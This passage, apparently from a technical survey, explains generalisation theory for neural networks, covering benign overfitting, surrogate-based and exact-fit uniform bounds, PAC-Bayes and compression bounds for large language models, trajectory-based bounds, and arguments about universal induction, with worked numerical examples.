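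The result also covers only three settings: the linear classifier, the spheres, and an infinitely wide network with exponential units, where the number of noise entries only has to grow as ln n. None of the three uses explicit regularisation, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence might still work for gradient descent with weight decay. For deep networks in general, they only conjecture that SGD finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities near the training points.

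### Benign overfitting

Linear regression with noisy labels is a good test of whether uniform convergence can be repaired. Suppose y = w∗·x plus noise of variance σ² = 1, and there are 10,000 examples. One feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1. Another million features have variance 0.0001 each, for a total variance of V = 100, and their true weights are all 0.

The shortest exact fit has zero training loss, so it reproduces all the noise. It does this mostly with the weak features, where the examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, so fitting the noise of one example hardly affects the prediction for another. The weights on the weak features have a total squared length of about nσ²/V = 100, which adds a squared error of 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 on a new example. The useful weight shrinks to about n/(n + V) = 0.99. The expected loss is about 1.01, compared with 1 for the best possible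 predictor.

This is called benign overfitting. In 2019 Peter Bartlett, Philip Long and colleagues gave nearly matching necessary and sufficient conditions for it to occur in the exact fit with the smallest norm. In this example, there must be far more than n weak features, and their total variance must be far below n.

Two-sided uniform convergence fails here for the same reason as it does for the linear classifier. Reversing the sign of all the label noise gives an equally likely training set. The predictor that fits the reversed-noise labels exactly is off by twice the noise on the original labels, so its loss on the original training set is about 4, while its expected loss is still about 1.01. Any class that includes such predictors has a gap of about 3 between training loss and expected loss.

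Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy's *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019) proves a general version of this failure for Gaussian regression. If a class contains the fitted predictor with probability above 2/3, its expected uniform gap cannot stay at or below 1.5σ² as n grows.

### Uniform convergence for a surrogate

The remedy that Negrea and colleagues propose is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler predictor g, the surrogate, and to account for the difference separately. On average over training sets, the generalisation gap of the trained predictor f is the average of

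[E(f) − E(g)] + [E(g) − E_n(g)] + [E_n(g) − E_n(f)].

Only the middle bracketed term needs a uniform bound. For regression, g is the smallest-norm exact fit to the labels without their noise. Nobody could compute g from real data, but the proof only requires that it exist. Reversing the noise doesn't change g, so the counterexample no longer works.

In the numerical example, the first bracket is about 0.01, which is the loss added by fitting the noise. The second is close to zero, and the third is about 1 because g misses each training label by exactly the noise. The sum is 1.01, the expected loss of f. Negrea and colleagues bound the second bracket uniformly over all surrogates. Their bound is about 0.11 here without its constant, and it goes to zero under the conditions for benign overfitting. For the first bracket, they use the existing analysis by Bartlett, Long and colleagues.

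They also show how to construct a surrogate by discarding information. In a version of the linear example, inputs are strings of bits and the label records whether at most half the bits are ones. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings obtained by flipping every bit of a training string. The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training example and redraws them at random for each prediction, so it rarely misclassifies these flipped strings. For 100 bits and 10,000 examples, the uniform bound for the original classifier is close to 1. After 30 bits are discarded, the bound on the gap is 0.00013.

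With this decomposition, uniform convergence can still serve as one step of a proof. The other two bracketed terms need their own arguments, and the surrogate has to suit the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter had already observed that deleting the noise part of the weights in their linear example gives a classifier with a good bound. They considered this an incomplete explanation because the original classifier keeps its noise. The decomposition completes the explanation only if someone can show by other means that the noise does little harm on new examples.

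### Uniform convergence for exact fits only

Koehler and colleagues keep the original predictor but restrict the class to weight vectors that fit the actual training data exactly. The predictor with reversed noise doesn't fit those data, so it drops out. Let T be the average squared length of an input. For Gaussian inputs and noise, they prove that with high probability every exact fit w of length at most B satisfies

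E(w) ≤ (1 + γ)·B²·T/n,

provided that B is at least the length of w∗. Here γ is a small number that shrinks as n^(−1/4). Apart from γ, the right-hand side is the square of the Rademacher bound BR/√n for linear predictors, with T in place of R².

The proof uses a theorem about Gaussian processes that replaces the whole matrix of training inputs by simpler random vectors. One of them, H, has the same distribution as an input. Up to small errors, every exact fit then satisfies

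E(w) ≤ (H·(w − w∗))²/n.

The product on the right is at most ‖H‖ times the length of w − w∗, and ‖H‖² is close to T when no small set of directions dominates. A more careful argument removes w∗ from the final bound.

In the numerical example, T is 101 and the squared length of the shortest exact fit is also about 101. Without γ, the bound is 101 × 101/10,000 ≈ 1.02, close to the true value of 1.01. γ may not be negligible at this sample size, so 1.02 indicates the limit but is not a guaranteed bound.

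The constant matters as much as the rate, because most uniform bounds are too loose by a factor of 2 or more, and a bound of 2σ² cannot establish that the expected loss approaches σ². Koehler and colleagues combine their bound with an estimate of the length of the shortest exact fit to recover the known sufficient conditions for benign overfitting and slightly extend them.

Their version also preserves the idea that small norms explain generalisation, which the surrogate proof does not. The bound covers every short exact fit, not only the shortest. If an optimiser returns a fit 10% longer than the shortest, the bound rises by 21%, from 1.02 to 1.23.

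### Other norms and other data

Gradient descent tends to find short weight vectors, but other optimisers can find different solutions. In some regimes, Adam is known to select the exact fit with the smallest maximum norm, meaning that its largest weight is as small as possible. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, extend results on benign overfitting to a family of norms that includes the maximum norm. Their results require independent features and noise without heavy tails, but the data need not be Gaussian.

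The sufficient conditions depend strongly on the norm. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, one useful feature and a million weak ones. If the norm is the ordinary length, it is sufficient that each weak feature has a variance far below 0.01. If the norm is the largest weight, the sufficient condition is a variance far below 0.00000001. The weak features in the numerical example have a variance of 0.0001, so they meet the first condition but not the second.

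Koehler and colleagues proved that the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights can overfit benignly on Gaussian data, if the number of weak features grows faster than exponentially with n. Barzilai and Shamir show that this is not true in general. When each feature is a fixed number with a random sign, and for a suitable noise distribution, the excess error grows at least as fast as σ²·ln n with constant probability. Assuming Gaussian data can therefore change the result as well as simplify the proof. For their positive results, Barzilai and Shamir analyse the selected fit directly through convex duality, so they extend benign overfitting without extending the uniform bound behind it.

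Koehler and colleagues describe a uniform bound over deep networks that fit the training data exactly as a remaining challenge. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, still consider it unclear whether uniform convergence can explain why practical networks don't overfit. They add that even a successful bound on the gap between training and test error would not explain why these networks reach a low training error on new kinds of problems.

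## Bounds that depend on the data and the training run

The union bound behind uniform convergence gives each of the N predictors in a finite class an equal share, δ/N, of the allowed failure probability δ. The shares only have to add up to δ, so we can give larger shares to the predictors that training is likely to return.

### Prior probabilities and compressed size

Before seeing the data, choose a probability distribution P over the predictors, called the prior, and give predictor f the share δ·P(f). By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

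E(f) ≤ E_n(f) + √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

A predictor with a prior probability of 1/1,000 gets the same guarantee as it would in a class of 1,000 predictors, even if F contains a trillion. The bound holds whether or not the prior is correct, but a poor choice of prior makes it loose.

A compression bound derives the prior from a file format. Suppose each predictor is stored as a file, and no file is the beginning of another. Then the values of 2^(−length), with length in bits, sum to at most 1, so they can serve as the prior, and ln(1/P(f)) is the file's length times ln 2. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the expected error rate of a network that fits into 10,000 bits is at most 0.26 above its training error. For a network that needs a million bits, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore vacuous.

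### PAC-Bayes bounds

Network weights are continuous, so any single weight vector may have a prior probability of zero. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") therefore apply to a randomised predictor, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for every prediction. Q, called the posterior, may depend on the training data, but the prior P may not. Let E(Q) and E_n(Q) be the expected and empirical error rates, averaged over draws from Q.

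The divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over draws w from Q, takes the place of ln(1/P(f)). In a countable class, the two are equal if Q always returns the same predictor f. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl(E_n(Q), E(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1),

where kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). This function is zero when a = b and grows as b moves away from a.

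Imprecise weights make the divergence smaller. Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the posterior has mean 0.5. If the posterior variance is 0.0001, the weight adds 4.2 to the divergence. If the network still works with a posterior variance of 0.5, the weight adds only 0.2.

### The first useful bounds for large networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than examples. They trained networks on 55,000 images to distinguish the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A network with 600 hidden units and 471,000 parameters reached a test error of 1.8% after ordinary SGD.

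They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights and the posterior on its trained weights. They then ran 200,000 more optimisation steps to minimise the bound, adjusting the mean and variance of every weight. The resulting divergence was 5,144, or about 0.01 per parameter. With δ = 0.025, the right-hand side of the bound is (5,144 + 15)/54,999 = 0.094. The randomised network's training error was 2.8%, and kl(0.028, b) reaches 0.094 at b = 0.161.

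The error rate is therefore at most 16.1%, and the measured test error was 3.4%. Five other networks, the largest with 2.4 million parameters, had bounds between 17.0% and 22.3%. On random labels the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous. This bound can therefore be used to distinguish a network that has learned a pattern from one that has memorised noise, unlike bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or uniform stability.

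But the guarantee covers the randomised network, which makes almost twice as many errors as the network SGD returned. The guarantee is also much looser than a test-set estimate. With 10,000 test images, the upper limit on the SGD network's true error is only about half a percentage point above its test error.

### Compressing a language model

The log loss of a language model has no upper limit, because the model can give the actual next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, bounded the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss on any token is at most 19 bits, and mixing raises it by at most 0.15 bits.

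They counted whole documents as examples because tokens in the same text are not independent. That left far fewer examples than parameters, so the model had to be extremely compressible. They fixed the random initial weights and trained only a short vector, which a fixed random matrix expands into changes to the network. The file then only needs to contain this vector and a few settings.

For a compressed model with GPT-2's smallest architecture, the bound is 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. With ordinary training, the bound for the same architecture is 70.76 bits. The compressed model's bound is fairly tight, since its loss on validation text is 10.53 bits. But the model predicts text much worse than the ordinarily trained one, whose loss is 4.35 bits, and it often writes ungrammatical text.

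Lotfi and colleagues also conclude that larger models generalise better, because the bounds for four larger models are lower. But the largest improvement is only 0.17 bits, and the bounds don't fall steadily with size.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that much milder compression is enough. Given the preceding text, the difference between a token's loss and its expected loss is zero on average. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sequences, so the number of tokens can replace the number of documents in the bound. They could therefore use publicly available models and compress them only by rounding the weights after training.

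| Model | Change to the model, besides mixing | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture, 124 million parameters | Trained in compressed form | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Rounded weights | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | Rounded weights | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 2 bits per weight | 6.39 | 14.97 |

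The bounds get worse with model size because a larger model needs a larger file. At 2 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model is 140 billion bits. With the 1.2 trillion tokens used for the LLaMA2 bounds, the square root in the bound is about 0.2. The loss has a range of at least 15 bits unless uniform guessing makes up more than half of the mixture, so the complexity term adds at least about 3 bits. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it adds about 1 bit.

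The guarantee is also narrower than one on expected risk, because it covers new next tokens only after the contexts in the evaluated text. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity it bounds is still informative, because an estimate of it for GPT-2 models has a 97.9% correlation with their accuracy on other tasks. But that correlation is with the estimate, not the bound, which rises as GPT-2 models get larger and better. The bound is also insensitive to long-range context, at 7.9 bits for a model that sees only four previous tokens and 7.6 for one that sees 1,024.

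Similar methods apply to other ways of adapting a language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers the choice of a prompt, and uses more informative priors because a uniform prior makes ln(1/P) very large. For example, a 50-token prompt from a 50,000-token vocabulary has ln(1/P) = 541 under a uniform prior, which gives a margin of 0.74 with 500 examples. A prior that gave likely prompts ln(1/P) = 150, or 3 per token, would reduce the margin to 0.39. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends non-vacuous bounds to training on tasks with checkable answers.

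An error bound for a surrogate g, an altered version of a classifier f, can also give a bound for f, because the error rate of f is at most that of g plus the share of cases on which they disagree. Estimating that share doesn't require labels. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives generalisation bounds from surrogates.

### Do the bounds improve with scale?

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by using the measured variation of the loss. Let q be the model's file size in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and V the vocabulary size. Up to a negligible correction to q, their bound on the expected loss of the smoothed and rounded model exceeds the original model's training loss by

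q·ln V + Σ·√q + √(2q) + (increase in training loss from rounding),

where Σ measures how much the loss varies around the model's own expectation. The largest term is now proportional to q instead of √q.

With V = 50,000, 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, q is 0.10. The first term is 1.1 nats, the third is 0.5, and the other two are each about 0.1 or less. The total is between 1.7 and 1.8 nats. If the training loss is 2 nats, the bound guarantees a perplexity of at most about 45, compared with 7 on the training text. The bound would be vacuous if it reached about 11 nats.

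They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 4 bits per parameter. They left out the largest model because rounding damaged it too much. The bound improved with model size because Σ and the rounding error both fell. The improvement came from the bound's smaller terms, because the two largest don't shrink at a fixed number of bits and tokens per parameter.

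A second argument suggests that q itself should fall. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, encoding each token with the current model's predictions, and both then train their models on that token. At the end, the receiver has the text and the trained model. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to send the text using the final model, is an estimate of the information in the model.

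If the loss follows the scaling law with data term B/D^b, this information per token is b/(1 − b) times the data term. For the 72-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, that is 0.044 nats, compared with 0.11 for a file with 3 bits per parameter. The two largest terms of the bound would fall from 1.7 nats to 0.8.

This smaller value is not a proven guarantee, because the subtraction uses an estimate where a proof would need a lower bound. For the Pythia models, the method gives looser bounds than counting parameters. Finzi and colleagues expect its bounds to become tighter than those from counting parameters at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. They acknowledge that the method takes the shape of the training curve as given and doesn't explain why the model contains so little information.

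### Bounds over the weights that training visits

Instead of compressing the final model, some researchers bound the largest generalisation gap among all the weight vectors that one training run visits. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most of these bounds have the form

largest gap ≲ √( (complexity of the path + its dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

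The simplest measure of complexity is the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover the path. A run of K steps visits about K weight vectors, so about K balls are always enough. In a version by Andreeva and colleagues, with losses between 0 and 1 and n training examples, this part of the bound is at most 2·√(2·ln K/n). For 100,000 steps and 50,000 examples, that is about 0.04.

The path's dependence on the training set is the difficult part. Andreeva and colleagues measure it by the logarithm of the largest factor by which this dependence can raise the probability of any event. Suppose the path reveals 50,000 random binary labels. If the path were independent of the training set, the probability that it matched every label would be 2^(−50,000), so the measure is at least 34,657. Its part of the bound is then at least 1.8, which makes the bound vacuous. If the data are continuous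 and every training set produces a different path, the measure is infinite.

Dupuis and colleagues instead use a PAC-Bayes divergence with a prior over whole sets of weight vectors. According to Leroux and colleagues, both measures are practically impossible to calculate for SGD or Adam on deep networks.

Unlike the dependence term, the complexity can be calculated from stored weights, and Andreeva and colleagues propose two refined measures of it. The first is the sum of powers of the edge lengths in the shortest tree connecting the visited points. The second, positive magnitude, is an effective number of points at a chosen scale s. For two points at distance r it is 2/(1 + e^(−sr)), which rises from 1 when they coincide to 2 when they are far apart. Both measures are smaller if training stays in a few tight clusters. The dependence term would remain unknown even with a perfect measure of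 the path's shape.

Tuci and colleagues remove that term by assuming that the whole path is stable when training examples change. If β is the stability constant, their bound on the average gap is proportional to β^(1/3). Suppose the number of examples, n, is 50,000 and the logarithm of the tree measure in their formula is 10. The bound is then 0.35 if β is 1/n. It rises to 2.1 if β is 1/√n, the order that Hardt and colleagues' analysis can give for one pass with shrinking steps. Calculating the bound for a real network would require a proven value of β, which is as hard to obtain as other stability guarantees for non-convex losses.

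These bounds cover the weights that training produces, without rounding or added noise. The survey describes this line of work as recovering non-vacuous guarantees, but it doesn't give a numerical value for any of the bounds. The computable part could still help compare training runs. A correlation between it and the observed gap would be evidence about what matters in training, but not a guarantee.

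### A guarantee for gradient descent on deep networks

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for networks with L hidden layers trained by gradient descent on the log loss. The main assumption is that, in the network's linear approximation at its random initial weights, moving the weights along some unit vector changes every training example's score towards the correct label at a rate of at least γ. The bound also requires inputs of length 1, fixed output-layer weights and a very wide network.

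If the product of step size and number of steps is of order n, the expected loss, averaged over all steps, is of order

L⁶/(nγ²),

up to logarithms. Earlier bounds for deep networks either shrank only as 1/√n or grew exponentially with L.

The proof still uses uniform convergence, but only over a small region around the initial weights. Moving these weights a distance of order 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors, along the assumed direction gives a reference network with almost no training loss. A very wide network is nearly linear in its weights close to initialisation, so the distance argument for convex losses still applies and shows that GD stays near the reference network. Apart from factors of L, the Rademacher complexity of this region is of order 1/(γ√n). Since the training loss is close to zero, the faster rate holds, which squares this quantity.

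This result covers the unaltered network at an average step, but it requires unrealistic widths. The required width includes a factor of n³L¹⁶, which is about 4 × 10¹⁶ for 1,000 examples and three layers, and further factors that grow as γ shrinks. The constant in the bound is unspecified. If it were 1 and γ were 0.1, it would take about 73,000 examples to bring the bound below 1, even ignoring the logarithms.

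Li and colleagues also trained two-layer networks of width 128 on a small artificial problem with p input features. The test error was about 0.15·p²/n, which matches the predicted rate. This suggests that the rate also holds for networks far narrower than the theorem requires, but the experiment doesn't test the dependence on depth.

### Following a single training run

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) analyses how training changes a network's outputs instead of bounding the error over a class of networks. Suppose two training examples have identical inputs but labels 0 and 1. The network always gives them the same output, so training can't remove the error caused by the difference between their labels. Under the squared loss, the gradient depends on the labels only through their sum, so this difference can't affect any test prediction either. More generally,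 Litman and Guo prove that if GD with infinitesimal steps never reduces a component of the training error, that component has no influence on test predictions.

For the squared loss, they also prove that the changes in the training outputs exactly determine the changes in the test outputs, even if the network moves far from its initial linear approximation. In an experiment, the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of 16.5%. The matrix that converts training changes into test changes depends on the test inputs and the entire training path. It describes how the fitted labels influence test predictions, but those predictions are accurate only if the true labels follow the same relationship.

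### Does generalisation require universal induction?

Ebtekar and colleagues want to explain low training error as well as a small generalisation gap. They argue that doing so for arbitrary new problems requires universal induction, which predicts by giving some weight to every possible computer program.

Their argument starts from the No Free Lunch theorem. Suppose an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and we observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. For each possible value at 0, exactly 19¹⁵ functions take that value and fit the observations. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives 0 at 0, while x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19, fits equally well and gives 9. Each of these two functions belongs to a class of 361 functions, so uniform convergence gives no reason to prefer one class over the other. Experience with other problems can't justify a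 preference either, because the theorem also applies to learning from that experience.

Solomonoff induction formalises the proposal to favour short programs. It averages the predictions of all programs, weighting each by about 2^(−length). The average gives the data at least w times the probability that a program of weight w gives them, so its total log loss exceeds that program's by at most ln(1/w). For a 1,000-bit program, this is about 693 nats, or 0.0007 nats per symbol over a million symbols. The bound requires no assumption about how the data arise.

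Program length depends on the programming language, so they also let the learner use all the information available to it, such as software and stored data. Their main theorem shows that, up to a constant, another predictor can outperform the learner only to the extent that that predictor's code contains information about the data that the learner lacks.

The theorem makes universal induction a strong standard of comparison, but doesn't show that generalisation requires it. No Free Lunch shows that a learner needs some preference among functions, but that preference need not be universal. The linear Reuters classifier, for example, generalises with a very specialised preference. The argument that generalisation requires universal induction is more plausible for general-purpose models, but even there Ebtekar and colleagues call it the only known answer, which doesn't prove that no other exists.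 The theorem also compares predictors without guaranteeing that any of them is accurate, and if the labels are coin flips, universal induction fails along with every other method.

The idea is harder still to apply to neural networks, because no computer can run Solomonoff induction and every computable predictor can do arbitrarily worse than some other computable one. The explanation also depends on what information counts as available to a network. Unless someone specifies this in advance, almost any success could be attributed to information the network already had.

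Some evidence suggests that networks favour simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that wide networks devote disproportionately large regions of their weight space to functions that much narrower networks can compute. They say it is not yet known whether this preference extends to all short programs, or what it implies for practical training methods. In an experiment by Lotfi and colleagues, language models trained on number sequences from short formulas kept their accuracy under heavy rounding much better than models trained on random sequences. This shows that learned patterns take up less space than memorised noise, but that would also be true if the learner's preference for simple functions did not extend to all short programs.
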